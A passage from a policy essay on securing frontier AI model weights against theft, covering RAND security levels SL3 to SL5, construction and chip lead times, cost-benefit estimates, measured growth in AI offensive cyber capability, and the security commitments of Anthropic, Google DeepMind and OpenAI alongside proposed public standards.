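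The published figures for clearances come from ClearanceJobs, those for accreditation from Holland & Knight, and those for chips from Thiergart and colleagues. The other figures are unsourced estimates, useful mainly for showing which decisions come first.

Some controls for higher levels take less time to put in place than controls for lower ones. A 24-hour wait before code changes is an SL4 control, but a developer could introduce it long before finishing the permitted interfaces for SL3. A developer that finishes each level before looking at the next will start some slow work too late.

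RAND generally recommends finishing one level properly before spending on the next, because the cost and effort rise steeply. But it advises an organisation that needs to climb several levels within a few years to start on the slow measures from the higher levels while still working on the lower ones.

RAND's "bottom lines" for SL3, SL4 and SL5 don't give timelines in months or years. For SL4, RAND says only that moving critical protections into hardware may change how companies set up data centres, and for SL5 that some of the work "may require years to implement". The estimates in the table are up to a year for most of SL3, one to two years for SL4 if the developer has to move its machines, and three years or more for SL5. They assume that the developer has money and staff available from the start.

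### Damage that later spending cannot repair

An SL5 site can't protect weights that were stolen before the site opened. The developer may not know about the theft, since state intruders often go unnoticed for years. If a model was kept on an SL2 network for its first year, moving it to a weight enclave protects it only against later theft. SL5 is therefore most useful for a model trained inside the enclave from the beginning.

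Leaked research ideas are just as hard to recover and may help a rival for longer. In its study of algorithmic insights, RAND reports that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a thief who obtained two years of ideas at once could match a model's performance using an eighth of the computing power.

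Stolen weights lose commercial value over time because rivals can build an equally good model more cheaply each year. The danger to the public may not fade in the same way, since a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so two years later.

A developer can replace a building or server whose history it does not know, but that means starting the lead time again.

### Working backwards from 2028 and 2029

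Thiergart and colleagues want frontier AI infrastructure to be able to reach SL5 by "2028/2029". The deadline for starting depends on which tasks can be done at the same time.

Tasks that run in parallel take as long as the longest one, so a developer that starts 24 months of construction and 16 months of vetting at the same time finishes both in 24 months. When one task must finish before the next can start, their durations add up. A developer can't install chips until the building is ready, so 24 months of construction and 6 months of installation take 30 months.

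The next table works backwards from the end of 2028 and the end of 2029. The last six months are for activating SL5, including a test in which hired attackers try to get past the building, machines and staff together, so everything else has to be ready by the start of July of that year. The durations are the same unsourced estimates as before.

| Chain of work | Time before activation | Latest start for the end of 2028 | Latest start for the end of 2029 |
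|---|---|---|---|
| Chip that needs a new security feature | 24 months of design, 12 of testing and production, 6 of installation | January 2025 | January 2026 |
| Chip whose finished design already has the feature | 12 months of testing and production, 6 of installation | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Shielded hall | 24 months of design and construction, then 6 of installing chips | January 2026 | January 2027 |
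| Vetted staff | 16.5 months | February 2027 | February 2028 |
| Software and procedures | 12 months | July 2027 | July 2028 |

On these figures, a developer that has done nothing by December 2026 cannot finish by the end of 2028. It could still finish by the end of 2029 if it started designing a hall in January 2027 and a chipmaker had a suitable chip design almost ready to manufacture. It would also need a site with permits and electricity, because the 24 months do not include finding one.

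The chip is the most doubtful part of the plan. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether accelerators that meet their requirements will be available in time. If no chipmaker has already planned the missing features, the developer has to wait for a later generation or use weaker chips and control more strictly who can touch them.

The target date may be too late for a developer whose models are close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. The SL5 Task Force says on its project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that SL5 will probably arrive after models reach that point on the default path. In her May 2025 talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said the effort was "probably about three years late", though she still thought it could succeed.

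### What happens when one chain slips

A developer that starts all the work in January 2027, with a suitable chip design available, would reach SL5 at the end of 2029. The hall determines that date because it takes 24 months to design and build, 6 to fill with chips and 6 to activate. If the developer did the same work one task after another, it would finish in May 2033.

| Change to the plan | When SL5 is active |
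|---|---|
| No change | End of 2029 |
| Vetting takes 6 months longer | End of 2029 |
| Construction takes 6 months longer | Mid-2030 |
| The chip needs a new security feature | End of 2030 |
| Extra money shortens vetting by 4 months | End of 2029 |
| Extra money shortens construction by 6 months | Mid-2029 |
| The developer already has a suitable hall with 12 months of construction left | End of 2028 |

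Paying for faster vetting doesn't shorten this plan, because the vetted staff would just wait longer for the hall. Paying for faster construction helps only until the build time falls to 12 months, because the chips take that long to arrive.

The developer with a half-built hall could reach SL5 a year earlier than the others, but it would have much less room for delay. It would need its vetted staff after 18 months, and vetting takes 16.5 months. A three-month delay in vetting would therefore push back the whole site by six weeks, though it would not matter in the original plan.

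Adding up typical durations also makes a plan look safer than it is. If a developer needs four chains to finish and each has an 80 per cent chance of finishing on time, the developer has a 41 per cent chance of being ready on the planned day, assuming the delays are independent. Starting the shorter chains early gives them spare time and improves the odds. These better odds are a stronger reason to begin vetting in the first year than the average vetting time is.

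### Activating SL5 within six months

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to have optionality, which means preparing enough to activate SL5 quickly if they later decide they need it. It does not ask every developer to operate at SL5 all the time. Its project page gives three to six months for activation, while the standard gives six.

Six months is enough for little more than the short lead times in the first table. On the day of the decision, the developer already needs:

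- a finished and inspected hall, with its power filters, vestibules and shielded racks
- accelerators with the required features and a record of who has handled them
- vetted custodians, guards and repair staff who have practised their jobs
- encryptors, storage media and the hardware that limits outbound data
- tested versions of the main training and research programs, ready to sign

The developer can then use the six months to load the weights, move researchers to terminals in secure rooms, disconnect the outside network and run the joint test. It also has to find and erase every other copy of the weights, including copies at partner companies. If customers already use the model, the developer must decide whether to withdraw the model from sale or leave a less protected copy outside the air gap.

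Few companies could afford to keep a hall full of new chips idle until that day. They would want to use it for ordinary work, but unvetted technicians and untracked spare parts would then gradually make the hardware less trustworthy. From the start, a developer could apply the rules that are hardest to restore, such as escorts, sealed deliveries and signed firmware. It could wait until activation to impose the air gap and the tightest output-rate limit, since both are easy to switch on if the software is ready.

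The decision also has to come early enough to protect the model during training. If activation takes six months and training takes four, the developer has to decide ten months before the finished model exists. Nobody can test the model at that point, so the developer would have to rely on a forecast of its capabilities. If the forecast were wrong, the developer could move the finished model to one of Nevo's proposed pilot facilities.

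### When early preparation pays

A simple test compares the cost of preparing with the loss it might prevent:

chance of needing the level × loss from lacking it > cost of preparing

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a developer has a 20 per cent chance of needing SL5, and that lacking it would then cause a loss of $50 billion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so spending $3 billion to avoid it would be worthwhile. The same spending would be worthwhile at any chance above 6 per cent.

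The test overstates the benefit of SL5, because SL5 would not stop every theft. It also leaves out the option of paying in stages. Suppose SL5 prevents 60 per cent of the loss, and the developer can spend $0.5 billion now on the slow items and the remaining $2.5 billion only if it activates SL5.

| Choice | Cost now | Expected cost later | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
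| Prepare now and activate if necessary | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $4 billion | $5 billion |
| Build everything now | $3 billion | $0 | $4 billion | $7 billion |

With these numbers, preparing is cheapest because the developer probably won't need to pay for the rest. It is better than doing nothing if the chance of needing SL5 is above about 2 per cent. Building everything now would be better only if the six-month wait for activation caused an expected loss of more than $10 billion in the cases where the developer needs SL5.

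The split between early and late spending is optimistic, though. A six-month activation can't begin without a finished hall and installed accelerators, which are expensive. The $0.5 billion covers only the extra cost of making them suitable for SL5, on the assumption that the company would have bought them anyway. If all the security costs were ten times higher, preparing would cost more than doing nothing.

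The answer also depends on whose losses are counted. A company may bear only a small part of the harm that a stolen model causes. If its share were a tenth, or $5 billion, preparing would cost the company more than it could expect to save, even if it were almost certain to need SL5. The same investment could still save the public far more than it cost.

Nevo argues that preparing does not in itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to use the tools until they are necessary. This is true of a spare power route or a tested encryptor, but less true of security engineers who could have done other work, or researchers who spend months rebuilding their tools.

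Waiting can also help when technology is improving. In mid-2024, RAND called confidential computing feasible in the near term but not ready for production. By 2026, developers could buy accelerators that offered much of it. A developer that delays buying chips may therefore get better ones, but waiting does not make a site or a building's structure easier to change.

### Attackers improve while the developer builds

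Each security level is defined by the attackers it must stop, so a developer that leaves its controls unchanged can fall to a lower level when attackers get better tools. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how quickly this might happen. It estimates the longest hacking tasks, measured by the time human experts need, that a model can complete alone with 80 per cent reliability.

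AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that tested models with the help of ten security professionals, found that the length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 (The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*).

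If one of these rates continued, AI could complete much longer tasks by the time a developer started using a control than when the developer specified it.

| Lead time | Growth if doubling takes 8 months | Growth if it takes 5.7 months | Growth if it takes 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months, for activation | 1.7 times | 2.1 times | 2.4 times |
| 24 months, for a shielded hall | 8 times | 19 times | 34 times |
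| 42 months, for a new chip feature | 38 times | 165 times | 490 times |

The table shows why a developer should not design a hall only for the attackers it faces today, but its larger numbers are not forecasts. The best models already complete nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, even with a limit on how much text they can process, so the tests can no longer measure them well (Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, 2026). A task that takes 34 times as long is also not 34 times as useful to a thief.

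AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. In results published in May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for an earlier version of the model.

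By December, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. AISI spent five months building it, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). The range has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

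These were easier conditions than an attacker would meet at a well-defended AI company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and nobody was defending the network. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. They also do not show that it could send terabytes of weights through a strict output-rate limit. AISI nevertheless thinks the models can probably do more than it measured, because they behaved in ways it had not seen before.

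The main consequence for the security levels is that criminals may acquire methods that RAND expected mostly from states. For example, AI that finds zero-days cheaply could close much of the gap between RAND's scores for criminal syndicates and states for that type of attack.

Suppose, for illustration, that a syndicate has a 30 per cent chance of breaking each independent security layer. It then has a 9 per cent chance of breaking both layers that SL3 requires. If AI raises its chance against each layer to 70 per cent, its chance of breaking both rises to 49 per cent. It would have a 24 per cent chance of breaking all four layers that SL4 requires, and the developer would need seven layers to bring the risk below 9 per cent.

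Criminals might soon have such tools. In 2025, AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability between openly available models and the frontier, and in 2026 it found that the gap had narrowed. If the gap stays that short, anyone could download a model with the abilities of GPT-6 Astra before the end of 2027, sooner than a developer could finish a shielded hall started that January.

Some of RAND's 2024 requirements already look slow. Its SL3 benchmark allows days for critical updates, but Haigh now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours. The 24-hour wait at SL4 would delay urgent repairs to the weight interface as well as malicious changes. A developer may need an emergency procedure that lets several reviewers approve a repair sooner without giving attackers a way around the wait.

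Physical limits should keep their value better than software defences. A model may find a flaw in a server's code, but it cannot make a slow cable carry more data or send a signal backwards through a data diode. It could still persuade an employee to replace the cable, or hide stolen data in permitted answers. Even so, a developer with limited money has good reason to plan physical limits early and leave room to update the software around them.

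Defenders can use the same models. The security company XBOW found that Claude Mythos Preview missed 42 per cent fewer vulnerabilities than an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and 55 per cent fewer when it could read the source code. A developer can give the model its own source code, which an outside attacker may not have. Nevo warns that defenders tend to adopt new tools more slowly than attackers, because they have to evaluate and approve them before changing critical systems.

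AI could also shorten some lead times by helping engineers write permitted interfaces, rebuild research tools and check code before signing it. It would probably do less to speed up pouring concrete, manufacturing chips or interviewing an employee's referees. A developer that expects this help can therefore start its security software later, but it can't delay work on the data hall, chips or staff by much.

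## What companies and governments have committed to, and what holds them back

A developer will not design a shielded hall or ask a chipmaker for new features until it decides it may need them. Frontier AI companies explain in voluntary safety policies how they will make such decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company built its policy on if-then commitments. If a model gains a certain dangerous capability, the company adds stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.

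### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic uses its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs) for its safeguards, so ASL-3 is not the same as SL3. ASL-3 covers misuse of a model as well as theft of its weights. A model triggers ASL-3 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it expected its upcoming models to be increasingly likely to reach that threshold.

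The standard covers criminals, corporate spies, employees, activists, terrorists and state programmes that attack widely without singling out a target, according to *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critique that quotes the policy. This range of attackers is close to RAND's OC3.

The main difference is which insiders Anthropic commits to defend against. It had always excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and on 14 May 2025 it also excluded sophisticated insiders acting on their own and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two reasons in its changelog. First, the main danger at this capability was that many people would get an unguarded model, which was more likely through a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards) than through theft. Second, too few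 employees could steal the weights to change the risk much.

The second reason is weaker than the first, because one employee who published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards. RAND's SL3 covers insiders with significant access. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 but not SL3's requirement to protect against insiders, which is the clearest difference between SL3 and SL2.

The controls themselves are more alike. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding list of the security measures it planned for ASL-3.

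| Area | RAND's SL3 benchmark | Anthropic's 2024 plan for ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Permitted interfaces only | Research tools without direct access, and temporary access that needs a stated reason and approval |
| Code changes | Approval by two people | Mandatory review, with more than one person authorising access |
| Software on staff devices | Fast security updates | Approved software only, and no access for devices that miss critical updates |
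| Decoys | Honeypots | Honeypots, including fake model weights |
| Hidden devices | Thorough searches, for example monthly | Regular sweeps with detection equipment |
| Testing | Elite outside team that simulates an insider | Outside testers who simulate insiders and compromised suppliers |
| Limits on outbound data | One possible design for an interface | Not on the list, but Anthropic added preliminary limits in May 2025 |

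According to the critique, Anthropic's promise to guard against corporate spies must cover spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Amazon and Google run Anthropic's models in their own data centres, so a dishonest employee there might start with physical access to the machines. Few SL3 measures would stop a skilled person who can open the server. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's partners could stop such an employee, because Anthropic does not publish enough about how they protect their copies of the models.

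### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

Anthropic dropped this approach in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It made the change because it thinks one company's pause might make the world less safe, by letting the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

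The July 2026 version links security to three kinds of capability:

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to create new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
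| Automating AI research | Ambitious security research, and central logs of all critical development work | Security roughly in line with SL4, plus limits on every insider, including the chief executive |

A model counts as automating AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of AI progress.

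Anthropic's recommendations stop at SL4, although for automated research it wants developers to show that theft would not help even users backed by "top-tier states". Only SL5 addresses the few operations that those states care about most, and a model that can automate AI research would be an obvious target for such an operation. Anthropic says the level should depend on the strongest plausible attacker, but it would let developers who follow a credible industry-wide safety regime stop treating each other as threats. Without such a regime, SL4 looks too low to meet Anthropic's goal for automated research.

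According to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic also explained the rewrite by citing RAND's view that strong protection against states is "currently not possible". RAND wrote this about SL5 in 2024, so it does not explain why Anthropic made no firm commitment to SL4.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances once it has a model that can automate AI research, or is about to have one:

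- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match their protection and delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

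None of these promises requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably when a state would have the most models to choose from. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

### Who checks Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must get an outside review of the report only if a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. A trust that helps govern the company can also request a review. The reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days.

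These reviewers assess Anthropic's reasoning about risk. The policy does not require them to try to steal the weights, which is what the outside testers in RAND's SL3 benchmark do. About once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the procedures worked. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision on whether the protection is adequate.

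### Anthropic's dates for better security

Anthropic sets its security targets in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. In the October 2026 edition, Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It also wants to have a central record of all critical AI development by 1 January 2027 and to use AI to search it for signs of theft or sabotage.

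In the same roadmap, Anthropic estimates that its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027". If that happened, the target date for its main security hardening would fall several months after its systems reached the capability that calls for SL4. Anthropic expects to have reached most of its goals by then, but the security improvements have the latest target date.

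Anthropic has also studied what much stricter security would involve. Its *Previous goals* shows that in February 2026 it was considering seven projects, including continuous vetting for people in high-risk jobs, confidential computing throughout research, and a trial in which researchers would never have direct access to the raw weights. It chose a small mock research environment under extreme security and a method for proving which weights produced an answer.

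In May it postponed the first phase of the mock environment from 15 May to 30 September so that the same people could work on general hardening. It also said that, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which powerful AI might arrive.

By October, Anthropic had run prototype workloads to measure how much such security would reduce productivity, and had examined the systems that would take longest to change for air-gapped work. It had not focused on matching physical security controls, "in favor of other work". It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon and had begun adding the necessary controls to its real systems. It had also started signing all internal traffic that carries model outputs, which exposed one harmless fault. As it builds more of its own data centres, it has added goals for their physical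 security.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Nevo compared two other companies' commitments in his 2025 essay for IFP. Google DeepMind used RAND's scale directly and planned to raise its security to SL2 for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass casualty event. Nevo points out that SL2 does not cover attacks by criminal syndicates or insiders.

OpenAI also described a dangerous capability, one that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely and more frequent. But Nevo found that the company had not committed to any specific security measure, benchmark or process for models with that capability. His comparison describes the two companies' policies in 2025, and either company may have changed its policy since then.

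| Commitment | Trigger | Attackers it covers | RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3, since May 2025 | Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Criminals, corporate spies, less sophisticated insiders | None cited, but near SL3 |
| Anthropic's recommendation to the industry, 2026 | New weapons of this kind, or automated AI research | Well-resourced teams, including state-backed ones for automated research | Roughly SL4 |
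| Google DeepMind, as Nevo described it in 2025 | Help with a mass casualty event | Opportunistic professionals | SL2 |
| OpenAI, as Nevo described it in 2025 | Higher risk of biological or chemical terrorism | None specified | None |

The two firmest company plans in the table differ by about one security level in the protection they set for similar dangers. If a rival's equally capable model is easier to steal, a thief who wants help with a biological weapon would choose that one, so the strictest company's security does little to protect the public.

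### What is known about actual levels

Outsiders have to infer companies' actual security levels. In *Security*, Thiergart guessed informally that most frontier developers were moving from SL2 to SL3, and she thought that some were at a "much lower" point. Her estimate is now well over a year old.

More recent evidence about Anthropic is mixed. In April 2026 an outsider told the company that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets software use a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the contractors used several models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, which they could access for about two weeks.

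Anthropic cut off the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. The contractors could use the models but never had the files, which is how a permitted interface should limit the damage. But the route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from a tip. An insider slowly copying weights would be harder to notice than contractors using models they weren't supposed to use.

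A blog post about Anthropic's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that the company's offline monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters. This monitoring may be aimed mainly at misuse of the models, but a gap in it would also help an insider experimenting with ways around an interface.

Anthropic's own publications suggest that it has most of the SL3 controls, has started on parts of SL4 and remains weaker than SL3 against skilled insiders. This is an inference, and an audit might find stronger or weaker security.

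Outsiders may not hear about security failures. The US government does not currently require most AI companies to report incidents, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS, which consulted 21 security experts. OpenAI did not report a significant 2023 breach to the authorities, because it believed the attacker was acting alone and had no link to a foreign government.

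### Public standards

The US government's AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Guo and Tomlinson's draft, NIST SP 800-239, is an early step towards them. NIST invited public comments on the draft from 27 July to 25 September 2026.

Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into four zones. The computing and storage zones hold the models and data, the access zone handles outside requests, and the management zone lets administrators control and monitor the machines. They suggest defences including stronger monitoring of the access zone, chips that verify their own firmware, and human approval before a model goes into service.

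Guo and Tomlinson's draft is much less demanding than RAND's benchmarks. It has no graded levels, so a company could not use it to claim protection against a particular class of attacker. It mentions that some high-security data centres can limit the rate of traffic in and out, but gives no rate. It also treats interruptions as a serious threat and recommends ways to keep training running when hardware fails. That suits a commercial data centre better than an SL5 site, where RAND would rather a system stay down than be repaired by breaking a security rule.

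Private companies can ignore the draft for now. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* notes that the government has written earlier NIST publications into its contracts, most notably SP 800-53, the catalogue that the SL5 standard adapts. If it does the same with this draft, companies that want federal business will have to comply.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compared widely used security standards with the needs of data centres that train frontier models, and found that the standards were designed for other purposes. For example, ordinary defences inspect traffic entering or leaving a data centre, but in a training cluster far more traffic flows between the machines inside. The foundation recommends adding AI-specific overlays to existing standards, as the SL5 Task Force has done.

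Until such a standard exists, the foundation wants operators to protect checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model) as strictly as their most sensitive systems. Operators make these copies to recover from faults, but each one is also a portable version of the model. The foundation also wants operators to isolate the network that administrators use to manage the servers, because an intruder there could take over a whole cluster.

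IAPS proposes a standard that starts with today's best practice and later adds levels designed to stop attacks by states. It also proposes two new posts at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund work on secure AI hardware and supply chains. Under its proposals, companies would share reports of attacks and near misses with governments and receive declassified intelligence in return.

Publishing the basic software rules first would soon give customers and insurers something to check, but the rules for buildings and chips might then come too late for data centres already under construction. IAPS itself warns that adding security to a finished data centre costs more and sometimes does not work. It would make sense to publish the physical requirements for the top levels alongside the basic software rules, even if few companies needed them yet.

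### Making companies comply

A standard changes little if nobody has to follow it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven US systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that an effective system needs capable leadership, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. When one of these was weak, more companies left gaps in their security. NIST's draft may eventually provide the requirements, but leadership, verification and enforcement would still be missing.

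The RAND team proposed four approaches for AI:

| Approach | Who would run it | Who would have to comply | Expected security | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by law | A new institute in the Commerce Department | Every developer of high-risk models | High, including against states | Heavy |
| Approval for government use | An extension of the existing approval scheme for cloud services | Developers that want to sell to the government | Medium | Medium |
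| Industry certification | A consortium of companies | Companies that choose to join | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | The companies themselves | Nobody | Low | Light |

Under the first approach, government teams would test developers' defences, and the institute could fine a developer or suspend its operations. Industry certification would rely mostly on the embarrassment of losing a certificate. The ratings are the team's judgements, because nobody has tried any of the first three approaches on frontier AI companies.

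The right approach depends on the security level. A consortium with good auditors could probably certify most of SL3. It could not easily judge protection against state attackers, because it would lack classified information about their methods. Members that had to pay for SL4 could also vote to weaken the rules. Mitch and colleagues note that overly strict terms could drive developers away from government contracts.

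Rewards could also help. Thiergart suggested giving companies cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations if they reach a certain security level. Either would be valuable to a company waiting for power and permits, and would partly make up for the time lost to the extra security.

### Nevo's national sprint

Nevo's essay for IFP proposes a two-to-three-year US government effort to ensure that the country could protect its most important models from any state if it had to. The White House would coordinate the effort, and defence, energy, commerce and intelligence agencies would do much of the work.

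The study of existing sites would also cover what a new site needs and which legal powers are missing. The Defense or Energy Department would then build the small pilot facilities. After that, the government and companies would build full-scale SL5 facilities together.

The pilot facilities would run models but not train them. Engineers there would test individual SL5 technologies, train staff and solve design problems before anyone paid for a large site. Government customers could run sensitive work in the pilots, which would also house finished models in an emergency.

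Nevo estimates that the full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government and its private partners would run them much like the Energy Department's national laboratories. IAPS reports that data centre operators plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so the industry as a whole could probably afford the sites. For example, a cost of $30 billion would be 10 per cent of one year's investment of $300 billion. A single company that paid the full cost would have much less left for its ordinary data centres.

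The plan would also give companies help they cannot buy. Every three months, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them using undisclosed software flaws, break-ins and employees' login details. DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and to prove that critical programs work correctly. Intelligence agencies would warn companies about foreign operations and speed up clearances for key staff.

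Nevo attributes the current lack of protection both to the time it takes to build defenses and to companies' weak incentives to invest in them. If US national security depended tomorrow on defending AI systems from hostile states, he writes, the country would "still be years away" from being able to do so. He also argues that companies will not invest enough on their own. If a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in a future war, the company's profits do not suffer in peacetime, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that do not.

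### Time, willingness or something else

If time were the only obstacle, companies would already be doing the slowest work. If they have not started, something else is holding them back, at least for now. A company may also be willing to act but depend on someone else. For example, a private company cannot search intelligence files, however much time or money it has, and only a chipmaker can add a circuit to its chip.

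Competition can make even a cautious company unwilling to tighten security. Suppose a company is three months ahead of a rival, and stricter security slows its research by 10 per cent. It loses a tenth of a month of its lead every month, so the rival catches up after 30 months, or after 10 if the slowdown is 30 per cent. If both companies accept the same slowdown, the lead hardly changes. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why Anthropic makes some of its promises depend on what others do, and why a rule for all companies could achieve more than an appeal to one.

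**SL3.** Lack of time is a weak excuse for not reaching SL3, because RAND published its benchmark in 2024 and most of the work takes a year or less. The remaining obstacles are inconvenience to researchers, the cost of a large security team, and doubts about whether skilled insiders deserve so much attention. Anthropic's 2025 decision to exclude such insiders from the threats it protects against fits this explanation, since it argued that the models did not warrant the protection and did not cite a lack of time.

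Uncertainty about what SL3 requires is a smaller obstacle. RAND is still preparing the detailed standard that auditors lack, but a company can take the weights off its researchers' laptops or give the researchers permitted interfaces without it.

Willingness probably matters most for SL4 too, though with more exceptions. A developer could have moved its weights to separate machines and begun cutting its outbound traffic at any time since 2024. Anthropic, which has published the clearest case for SL4, still will not commit to it alone, citing competition. Thiergart thought that SL5 would require industry and government to work together, but that SL4 and below would not.

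The exceptions are mostly in hardware. A developer cannot inspect the code inside a GPU without the manufacturer's help, and the Foundation for American Innovation notes that buyers have little bargaining power because few companies make the key parts. Time is now also a constraint for anyone who has not started. If SL4 takes one to two years and AI could automate research in early 2027, a decision made now would come too late for the first models with that ability.

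The time required explains the lack of progress much better at SL5 than at lower levels. A developer that wants to train frontier models at SL5 needs a shielded hall, chips with features that are not yet on sale, and staff it may be unable to vet properly without the government's help. More money shortens some of these waits but cannot remove them. Developers also had no detailed design to work from until the SL5 Task Force published the first version of one in March 2026.

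But today's shortage of time comes partly from earlier choices. By rough estimates, a developer that had started building a shielded hall in mid-2024 could have had it full of chips by about the end of 2026, though the chips might have lacked some features. Anthropic's doubts in May 2026 show how the delay can continue. Working on something quicker can seem sensible if isolated networks take longer to build than powerful AI takes to arrive, but a company that reasons this way every year will never start building one.

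Anthropic's choice was still defensible. An attacker looks for the weakest point, so a year of general hardening may prevent more thefts than the first year of work on an air-gapped site. Anthropic could also use its prototype to measure lost productivity without thick walls or guards. The risk is that it keeps postponing physical controls for more urgent work, although they are among the slowest to build.

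RAND claims that developers could build a restricted SL5 facility for finished models today, which further limits the time argument. For that narrow purpose, developers mainly lack a customer willing to pay for a data centre with fixed software and slow connections. A government with a few highly sensitive uses is a more likely first customer than a company serving millions of people, so Nevo's pilots are a sensible place to begin. The pilots would not solve the harder problem of protecting a model while researchers are still training and changing it.
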